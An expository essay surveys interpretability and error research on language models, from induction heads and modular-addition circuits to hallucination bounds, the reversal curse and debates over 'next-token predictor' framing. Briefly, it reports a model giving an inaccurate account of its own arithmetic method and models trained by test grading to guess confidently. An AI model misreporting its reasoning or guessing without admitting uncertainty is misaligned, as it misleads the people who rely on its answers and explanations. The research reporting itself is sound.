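*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how small transformers make B more likely after A if A was followed by B earlier in the text. This takes two attention heads (separate units of the attention operation) in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Michael Jordan" and later "Michael" again. The first head adds information about the preceding token to each token's list of numbers, so the list for "Jordan" records that "Michael" came before it. When the network reaches the second "Michael", the later head gives most of its attention to tokens whose lists record a preceding "Michael". It finds "Jordan" and raises that token's score as the next token.

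This works whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on sequences of random tokens. They feed the model such a sequence and then repeat it, and an induction head makes the repetition easier to predict. No corpus contains the sequence, so corpus counts don't help predict the repetition.

The induction rule is also far shorter than an n-gram rule, because it needs no table of counts. The index described in *Infini-gram* takes 7 bytes per token, or 35 terabytes for 5 trillion tokens.

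It is less clear how much of a model's behaviour the rule covers. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as the fall in a model's loss as the context gets longer, and measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. In 34 transformers, the heads appeared during training at the same time as a sudden improvement on this measure. Changing the architecture shifted both together. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the improvement, which is good causal evidence, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

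The measure is also rather broad, because a model can lower its loss late in a document by copying names without being able to learn a new task from a few examples, which is what many people mean by in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a rival candidate, function-vector heads. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, but the core principle stays the same.

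### Two ways to add

The clearest case of a network following a short rule comes from a toy problem. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly memorised these pairs but did badly on the others. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. The early and late networks fitted the training data equally well but computed very different functions.

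Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the late network does. It places each number *a* on a circle, at the angle 2π*ka*/113 for some whole number *k*. To add two numbers it adds their angles, using standard identities for sines and cosines. Each possible answer *c* then gets a score proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This score is highest, at 1, when *c* is the correct answer. One value of *k* is not enough, though, because a wrong answer can score almost as high. With *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too large scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five values count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

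This formula needs only ten numbers, the five values of *k* and a weight for each, while the network has more than 200,000 weights. It accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, over every pair of numbers and every possible answer. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen pairs fell. When they removed the five frequencies from the network, it did no better than guessing.

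Even here, the training recipe does not fully determine the method a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later experiments in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same task, and argues that these circuits all implement one abstract algorithm.

Models trained on general text do ordinary arithmetic far less neatly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four of them, mainly the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to answer without writing out any steps. The researchers ran the model on one problem while replacing a single component's output with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made the right answer much less likely, they counted the component as part of the "circuit".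 They then kept the circuit and replaced everything else with average values. This preserved 96% of the score for the correct answer, measured against a baseline in which everything was averaged out.

Inside the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for each of the four operations, or 3,200 over 16 layers. (A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers that a layer computes.) Most of them respond to a recognisable pattern. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even. Each neuron contributes a little, and for 226 − 68 the contributions add up to give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91% of the neurons to a type, although they had defined the types after looking at the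 patterns.

Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the problems where that type should apply. The other heuristics made up for much of the loss. The problems the model got wrong had more relevant heuristics on average than the ones it got right, but the neurons had added slightly less to the correct answer's score. Someone with the complete list of heuristics would still have to add up their contributions to learn whether the model gets a particular sum right, which is close to running the model.

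Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", many of which are active for one recognisable kind of input. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another looks up the last digit, which is 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, so asking a model is not a reliable way to discover its rules.

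The lookup feature was also active in unexpected places, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995, and the feature helped to predict the year. The rule about final digits is very short, but it is much harder to say how the model detects that a citation calls for addition. Lindsey and colleagues leave that as an open problem.

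### Planning a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent possible rhymes before it begins a line, even though it produces one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although the researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led to "habit" and changed earlier words to fit. In 25 other poems, they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

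They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed planned words in the other poems, or the model does not always plan. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed much simpler tests, which do not require training a second network.

Predictable behaviour need not be planned, however. A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is perfectly predictable but plans nothing. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses this example to argue that reading a future word out of a network's internal numbers is not enough to show planning. The internal representation must also cause the later word and shape the words that lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes places in a network where the rhyme can be read out from places where replacing the numbers changes the rhyme.

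By this standard, the Qwen 3 models that Hanna and Ameisen tested, which have 0.6 to 14 billion weights, plan very little. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest usually got "an" right, and when the researchers switched off its features for the coming word, its accuracy on these cases fell. In rhyming couplets, activating the features for a new rhyme changed the last word in about 40% of the larger models' attempts. But the rest of the line did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line had.

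These results count against a single general rule for planning, though they do not contradict the results for Claude, which is a different model. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models they studied have separate mechanisms for separate tasks. They think a model is more likely to learn a mechanism if its task is common in the training text and matters for the loss, and if the model has spare capacity. Even in the cases with "an", only a small proportion of the influence on the prediction passed through the planning features. Much of the rest probably came from features that simply make an article more likely.

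### What decides which rule applies

The percentages in these studies cannot be compared directly. The formula for modular addition covers everything a tiny network does. Nikankin and colleagues' 96% applies to four-token sums that the model already gets right. Lindsey and colleagues studied a general-purpose commercial model and report "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present only the successes, and say that even in those cases they captured a small fraction of the mechanisms.

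Their method also doesn't explain why the model's attention selects the information it does, which is part of what we would most like to know. It copies the attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier token contributes, from the original run and treats them as fixed. Hanna and Ameisen's circuits depend on the same assumption, so both trace only what the network does with information after attention has selected it. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' own examples, where the model gives the opposite of "small", their method misses a crucial step that seems to work by changing where the attention goes.

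Studies that examine the network only from outside have the same gap. Nguyen can usually find a short rule that matches a prediction, but has no rule for choosing it. So there is good evidence that many individual predictions follow short rules, some based on the corpus and some on the context alone. Nobody has yet shown that the procedure for choosing among those rules is short. We can't infer its length from the size of the network, since a network with 200,000 weights turned out to implement a formula with ten numbers.

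## Do models' errors follow from next-token training?

People may be able to guess where a model will go wrong without knowing which internal rule it will apply. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying the problem that training prepared a system to solve, then looking for tasks where habits suited to that problem would get in the way. The paper compares the resulting errors to back pain, which people get partly because the mammalian spine evolved for walking on four legs. For a language model, the problem is predicting the next token of internet text, which is called autoregression. Because the method ignores the network's internals, its success would support the view that a model's behaviour follows from its training recipe.

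### Three predictions from Bayes' rule

Suppose a model has to decode a message written in a simple cipher. It should choose the output with the highest probability given the input, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

The second factor is how common the output is as a piece of text. If a network's estimate of the first factor were exact, the second wouldn't matter here, because only one output fits the coded message and the first factor is zero for all the others. But the estimate is never exact, so several outputs remain possible, and the more common ones have an advantage.

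In one of McCoy and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence saying that some names "were chanted", but it wrote "were changed". Suppose, with invented numbers, that by the model's estimates the coded text favours "chanted" by 9 to 1, but "changed" is 50 times as common as "chanted" in such a sentence. The odds are then 50 to 9 in favour of "changed", a probability of 85%. If the coded text favoured "chanted" by 10,000 to 1, the probability of "changed" would be only 0.5%.

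The team predicted that models would be more accurate when the correct output is probable text. They also predicted higher accuracy on tasks that are common in the training data, since a model trained on few examples of a task has a noisier estimate of the first factor. They expected the input's probability to affect accuracy less, because networks usually handle new examples of a familiar task well.

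### Ciphers, counting and sorting

They tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 11 tasks, most of which a short program could do perfectly. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common or probable version | Accuracy, rare or improbable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | Output | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Output | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | Output | 83% | 2% |
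| Encoding a cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Task | 42% | 23% |

The cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The probable answers were ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?". To make improbable answers, the team replaced some words with unlikely ones and shuffled the word order, giving, for example, "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?".

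GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages correctly when their letters were shifted by 1, 3 or 13 places, the three most common shifts in web text, but fewer than 3% for every other shift. A person who can decode a shift of 13 can probably decode a shift of 12 as well. Some of GPT-4's wrong answers were famous quotations, including "To be or not to be", as we would expect if those answers depended mostly on how probable the output was in general and very little on the input.

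Similarly, when the models counted the words in a list, their accuracy often jumped at multiples of 10, which are common numbers in text. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in text (a rank correlation of 0.84) than with how large the number is (0.70). Of the five models, only Llama 3 did not show this. In the sorting test, all five were better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order, which the team estimated to be 150 times rarer in web text.

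Input probability had little or no effect on most tasks. The clear exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, where a model can answer only if it has learned the date.

McCoy and colleagues point out that other kinds of training could produce the same errors. Any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likely outputs, and any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. The tests therefore support the idea that training statistics affect errors, but they don't show that predicting one token at a time causes them.

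### What reasoning and tools changed

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. Output probability still affected o1's performance. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, both much higher than the earlier models' scores.

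The effect of task frequency on accuracy nearly disappeared with o1, which scored about the same on the common and rare tasks in each of five pairs. The team suspected that the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded shift ciphers of 12 and 13 equally well when the answer was a probable sentence, but did worse on 12, the rarer shift, when the answer was less probable.

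Some of the difference also appeared in the length of the reasoning. Given lists of words, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. The shift ciphers showed the same difference in length, while the other three pairs did not. But length is an imperfect measure of how hard a problem is for a model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the length of reasoning reflected how hard people find a problem more than how likely the model was to fail.

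Later tests on reasoning models found some errors that fit next-token training and others that need a different explanation. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few characters in each to make it trivial. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the task is to decide whether all of them can become the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some thought. In the easy version there are 15 purple and 15 yellow, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon. Models that solved the originals often failed the easy versions by reusing the original reasoning. Every model did better on versions that kept the easy logic but changed the setting, for example to football fans who switch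 teams. We would expect this from next-token training, since the easy version is almost identical to a common online text with a different answer.

Malek and colleagues attribute many other failures to length. When asked to count occurrences of one to six given words in a paragraph, o1 solved at least 95% of the problems within five attempts, but its success rate fell below 40% with three or more words and a much longer text. Small chances of error add up over the many steps of this task, as they do in long generated texts, even when the subject is common.

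The most recent evidence on rare tasks comes from programming. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 problems to solve in Python and in five obscure languages. The best models solved every problem in Python, but the highest score in the obscure languages was 11.2%, even though the models had the documentation and could correct their programs after seeing the errors. Python has between 340 and 60,000 times as many public code repositories as these languages.

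This looks like a very large effect of task frequency, but the designers of these languages also made them hard to use on purpose. The scores don't follow rarity closely either. The highest was in Befunge-98, which has 86 repositories. The best score in Brainfuck, with 2,028, was 6.2%, and no model solved anything in Whitespace, which has 125. (Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.)

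A follow-up a few months later largely overturned the result for systems with tools. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six coding agents, which could edit files and run programs, on four of the five languages. The best agent must have solved at least 88% of the problems, because it scored 88 percentage points higher than the worst. *Frontier Agents and Metaprogramming* (2026), an article about the study, explains that the strongest agents wrote Python programs to generate the obscure code instead of writing it directly, which turned a rare task into a common one. McCoy and colleagues had expected something like this, because their own tasks are easy for a system that can run code.

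### Facts that appear only once

Language models also make plausible but false statements, usually called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would cause some hallucinations even if the training text contained no errors.

They divide all plausible statements into *V* valid ones and *E* false ones, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then use the language model as a classifier, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. To test the classifier, they use a mixture in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are random false ones. The model's rate of false statements then satisfies

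false statements ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives the accepted statements and the total the training distribution gives them.

To see why this holds, suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 10% of the false statements. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/*E*, so together it produces them more than 10% of the time. False statements make up half the test, so these mistakes add only 5 percentage points to the misclassification rate, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose the classifier also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training distribution. If δ is zero, the model gives 10% of its probability to rejected statements. The valid ones can account for at most *V*/*E* of that, since each has a probability of 1/*E* or less. The rest must go to false statements.

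Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability up or down would reduce the loss. Human feedback can undo this calibration. The argument applies to any method of fitting a distribution to text, so Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination comes from writing one word at a time.

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Imagine a corpus with ten statements of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's and one each for two people who are not famous. Two of the ten statements concern someone mentioned only once, so the "singleton rate" is 20%. Alan Turing devised a method that uses this rate to estimate how often the next statement will concern someone new. The model has no information about a new person's birthday, and a random date is wrong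 364 times in 365. The model could avoid the error by writing "I don't know", but that would make δ large if people in the training text usually gave a date.

Ten statements are far too few for the theorem to apply. For *N* training statements with a singleton rate *s*, the bound for birthdays, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

false statements ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With *s* at 20% and δ at zero, the minimum error rate is about 8% for a million statements and 18% for 100 million. For 10,000 statements the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem doesn't rule out an error rate of zero. The result is often summarised as saying that a model will hallucinate at least as often as facts appear once, but this is accurate only for very large collections. It also assumes that people ask about each person as often as the training text does. The errors fall mainly on people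 the corpus never mentions, since a model could memorise the ones who appear once.

*Innovation* (2026) points out a weakness in an earlier version of this theory, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. That version defines truth only in terms of the training distribution. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper largely avoids this objection by allowing any set of statements to be valid, including true ones missing from the corpus. But its theorem about singletons still assumes facts that nobody could work out from other facts, and much of what people ask a chatbot does not involve such facts.

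Evidence also suggests that missing facts cause only some of the errors. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding text in the article, and as recalled if the model could also answer separate questions about it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. But without written-out reasoning, it recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited. Reasoning narrowed this gap from about 21 points to 12.5. These results are compatible with the theorem, because it gives only a minimum for one kind of error and few facts in Wikipedia are likely to appear just once in a training corpus. They suggest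 that models have trouble recalling rare facts even when they have learned them.

Kalai and colleagues have a different explanation for why hallucinations survive the later stages of training. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined do this, and developers who train models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and penalising wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. Answering with 80% confidence then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point on average, so "I don't know" is the better choice. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many of the errors come from the grading. It also concerns a choice that developers make after pretraining,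 which nobody could deduce from next-token prediction.

### The reversal curse

Errors in recalling a fact backwards seem at first to follow directly from next-token training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on made-up facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. When the name came first in training instead, the model, given the description, assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

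The model could infer the reverse if the original sentence was in its context, but it had failed to learn the reverse from training. The team also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. That result is less clear, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data.

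Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A. The loss for that sentence neither rewards the model for producing A after B nor prevents it from doing so, so the result depends on how the network generalises, as with any context missing from the corpus. Berglund and colleagues called their finding surprising, which suggests that the reversal curse is easier to explain from next-token training in hindsight than it was to predict.

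Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained on each text twice, once with the word order reversed but names left intact, and greatly improved performance on reversals. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept the usual objective and changed only the fine-tuning data. Their billion-weight model went from almost no correct reversals to 50%.

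In the controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders of a fact made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. But a model that answers correctly in both directions may not have learned that the two statements express one fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models trained with objectives that reduce the reversal curse and found signs that these models store the forward and reverse versions as separate entries.

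The reversal curse has become much milder for ordinary facts in large models. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, which counted only facts the model had stored, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce. But these facts may well occur in both orders in the training data, so we can't tell from these results whether GPT-5 would learn the reverse of a fact that appeared in its training data in only one order.

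### Predicting the direction but not the size

McCoy and colleagues' method is good at predicting which of two similar tasks will be harder for a model, but it can't predict how much harder. Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect GPT-4 to decode improbable sentences less accurately, but not to expect an accuracy of 13% rather than 40%. GPT-4 failed on nearly all rare shifts, yet Claude 3, which also learned by predicting text, decoded some of them well. To predict the size of the effect, we would need to know how noisy each network's estimates are, and the only practical way to find out is to test the network.

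The predictions also become less definite as developers add more kinds of training. McCoy and colleagues say that o1 scores better because it was trained to reason, and that it remains sensitive to probability because it was trained on next-token prediction. Both explanations are reasonable, but together they could fit almost any result between GPT-4's scores and perfect ones. To make a sharper prediction, researchers would have to state in advance how much of the original effect a given amount of reasoning training will remove.

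## Does a simple recipe produce a simple model?

Because a language model learns by predicting text, researchers can guess the direction of some of its errors. Some writers go further and treat the training objective as a description of the finished model. In their view, a language model is just an estimate of how human text continues, and later training only adjusts that estimate.

### The argument from the recipe

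Shanahan (2022) argues for this view in *Talking About Large Language Models*. According to Shanahan, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" into a model is really asking which words are likely to follow that phrase, given the statistics of the public corpus of human text. The same is true of someone who types "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to". The first answer is fact and the second is fiction, which matters to the reader but doesn't change what the model does.

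In his view, human feedback hardly changes this account. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom some people revere and others hate. A pretrained model that continues "Boris Frump is a" might be equally likely to produce praise or a crude insult. After fine-tuning with raters who favour neutrality, it might produce "a well-known politician". The model now favours likely words that the raters would approve of, but it is still a model of human text, only "slightly skewed". Developers could in principle get the same model from ordinary pretraining by adding enough of the raters' writing to the corpus to outweigh the insults.

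In *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), a post on the blog ADD / XOR / ROL, Halvar Flake describes language models geometrically. Each token is a point in a space with many dimensions, a text is a path through these points, and the model is a function that takes the recent path and gives probabilities for the next point. Training fits the function to human writing and then adjusts it away from paths that people dislike. Flake finds it as odd to ask whether such a function has values as to ask a meteorologist whether a weather simulation might wake up. For him, safety means bounding the probability that the function generates an undesirable sequence. Anyone with the model can compute the probability of a single sequence, but there is not yet a way to add up the probabilities of all the undesirable ones, partly because people can only describe "undesirable" by giving examples.

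A related argument is that pretraining gives us no reason to think a model has aims of its own. Pretraining scores each prediction separately, against text that somebody has already written. A model therefore gains nothing by steering a document towards words that are easier to predict later, and a perfect predictor would just return the right probabilities for every context. GPT-4's extra ability over GPT-2 has presumably gone into making better predictions. The argument seems right about what the pretraining loss rewards, but it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which scores whole replies.

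Neither Shanahan nor Flake claims that models are easy to predict. Shanahan calls the distribution "unimaginably complex", and Flake compares the paths to strange attractors, the tangled trajectories of chaotic systems. Flake's weather simulation is also a poor example of simplicity, since its basic equations fit on a page but its forecasts become nearly useless after a couple of weeks. Both writers mainly object to words like "belief" and "values". Concluding that the model is simple requires the further premise that a function is about as complicated as the objective that produced it.

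### What an objective leaves out

That premise is false in general. "The fastest car wins" fully states the aim of a race but doesn't describe an engine. Likewise, the formula for the cross-entropy loss gives every possible function a score without describing any of them.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call a closely related mistake the redescription fallacy. It consists of arguing that a system can't have some capacity because a more basic description of it is also true. A piano is a collection of hammers hitting strings, but it can still produce harmony. The basic description rules out a capacity only if there is separate evidence that no system fitting that description could have it.

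Flake has faced this objection. He used to call language models matrix multiplication with some nonlinearities in between, until somebody pointed out that a brain is just proteins and currents. He conceded that his phrase was simplistic. In his longer answer, he also says that nobody can begin to estimate the probability of a person's next sentence, while the calculation is trivial for a language model. But that calculation is done by running the model, so it could be done just as well for a model of any complexity.

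Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give four replies to the claim that a system trained only to predict words cannot represent the world. First, people learn a great deal from statistical patterns, so the claim would cast doubt on human understanding too. Second, representing the world may be a good way to predict words, since some grasp of physics helps to predict a physics textbook. Third, models have acquired abilities that nobody trained them for directly, such as picking up a task from a few examples. Fourth, researchers have found representations inside networks.

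Their main example is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained only to predict the next move in lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as F5 D6 C3, without the rules or any picture of the board. The trained network nevertheless keeps track of the board. A second program could tell from the network's internal numbers whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers left out all the training games that began with one of them, the model played games with that opening just as well.

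Othello-GPT also shows how a simple task can produce a complicated solution. The rules of Othello fit in a paragraph, but Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge later work suggesting that the network computes its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" confuse the process that shaped it with what happens inside it. His example of the difference is Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model must track the number of characters in the current line. Using a separate feature for each count would require a hundred features for hundred-character lines, and a single number that grew with the count would be too imprecise. Instead, the network represents the count as a position on a coiled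 curve in six dimensions and compares it with the line width by something like a rotation.

However, the example is weaker evidence of complexity. The mechanism is strange, but it carries out a short rule, which is to start a new line when the next word won't fit. Alexander shows that the objective doesn't describe the function, but not whether the right description is long or short.

Shanahan concludes from a thought experiment that the final model matters more than how people made it. He imagines building a model with human feedback alone. An astronomical number of raters would begin by rewarding fragments such as "the cat" whenever they appeared among random tokens. After geological ages, the model would have abilities comparable to those of a pretrained one. If two such different recipes can lead to similar models, we can't learn much about a model from the length of either recipe.

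### How far the comparison with evolution goes

Alexander also compares training with evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Similarly, a model trained to predict the next token need not contain anything like a thought about the next token.

Alexander admits that the analogy is "slightly off". In his full scheme, evolution corresponds to the AI companies, which want profit, and next-token prediction corresponds to how a brain learns during its lifetime. According to a prominent theory in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. He keeps the evolutionary version because it is easier to teach.

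The mismatch matters when we count bits. Evolution cannot set each connection in a brain directly. It changes the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes (about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each), and the resulting brain has to learn most things for itself. Pretraining adjusts every weight directly, so the weights are more like the connections in an adult brain than like a genome. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention that mutations are random, while training moves the weights towards lower loss. They don't think this difference affects their question about representation, and it probably doesn't affect this one much either, since both processes keep what works.

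*Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (Zack Davis, 2023) uses the analogy more ambitiously, in a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir points out that evolution optimised humans only for passing on their genes, yet humans invented condoms and ice cream. He expects AI systems to end up with drives equally remote from their training objective. Simplicia replies that developers are not in evolution's position, because they choose the training data as well as the criterion. She also thinks he is making the wrong comparison, because modern human behaviour resembles that of our ancestors, who also made friends and told stories, even though it has no visible relation to genetic fitness. Doomimir answers that this looks like a success only to someone who already has human tastes.

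The dialogue doesn't settle this, but the analogy with evolution does show that the same criterion can produce results of very different complexity. The pressure to leave descendants produced both humans and the bacterium *E. coli*, and our genome is several hundred times longer. Genome length is a rough measure of complexity, since an onion's genome is several times longer than ours. We can't tell from the analogy where a language model falls in such a range.

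### How many bits specify a model?

A model's simplicity can be measured by its description length, the number of bits needed to specify it. Writing out every weight of a model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. The alternative is to specify how to make the model, which requires the training code, the data, the random-number generator's seed, and an exact account of the arithmetic.

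An exact recipe must specify the order of addition, because computers round after each step. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting differences can grow over a long training run until the weights no longer match. But specifying the order takes few bits. The random seed is also short, although the starting weights generated from it look incompressible.

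All this might take a few megabytes, apart from the data, which are far larger than the weights even after good compression.

The model is simple relative to its data, in the sense that someone who already has the corpus needs only a few more megabytes to determine every weight. For someone without the corpus, the weights file is a much shorter description than the corpus and those megabytes together. It may be possible to shrink the file. Engineers often round weights to 4 bits, which reduces it to 3.5 gigabytes with only a modest loss of quality but slightly changes the function. Some bits are also redundant, because reordering a layer's neurons changes the file but not the function. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, this redundancy is about 118,000 bits, which is negligible in a file of this size.

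Even with the corpus, the short description is very hard to use. In the 1980s the physicist Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth as roughly the time its shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it. A million alternating digits are shallow because their program finishes almost at once, and so are a million coin tosses, because their shortest program just prints them. A complete table of chess endgames is much deeper. The rules of chess and a search procedure specify it in a few pages, but computing it takes an enormous number of steps.

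Given their training corpus, trained weights are probably deep in the same way. The first three training stages of the larger Olmo 3 model would have taken a single graphics processor about 130 years. This is still a guess, because nobody can rule out an equally short program that produces the weights quickly, though nobody has proposed one. A recipe can therefore determine a model completely and still be of little use for finding out what the model does, just as the eight bits of Rule 110 determine its millionth row but are of little use for working out what that row contains.

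### Why networks with room to memorise often generalise

In Davis's dialogue, the optimist, Simplicia, describes neural networks as "just curve-fitting". She adds that a language model is a finite-order Markov model, in which the next token depends on a limited number of earlier ones. Both descriptions are accurate, but they leave the model's behaviour mostly undetermined, because training covers almost none of the possible contexts. Simplicia is surprised that networks still behave sensibly on inputs they weren't trained on. She cites a network that learned addition on a 59-hour clock from 80% of the possible sums. About 10¹²³⁰ functions agree on those sums but differ on the rest, and the network learned the one that is addition.

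In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on randomly chosen labels. The networks learned the labels almost perfectly, which they could do only by memorising them. The same kinds of network did well on new images when trained with the correct labels, so limited capacity does not explain why they learned patterns that generalise.

A popular explanation is simplicity bias: among the functions that fit the data, networks tend to arrive at ones with short descriptions. A toy calculation shows how this could happen without anyone designing for it. Suppose a network is specified by 1,000 randomly set bits. A function that requires particular values for 20 of the bits, and works whatever the others are, is produced by about one setting in a million, while a function that requires particular values for 500 bits is produced by only about one in 10¹⁵⁰. Simple functions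 take up far more of the possible settings, so a search that doesn't strongly favour particular settings will usually find one of them first.

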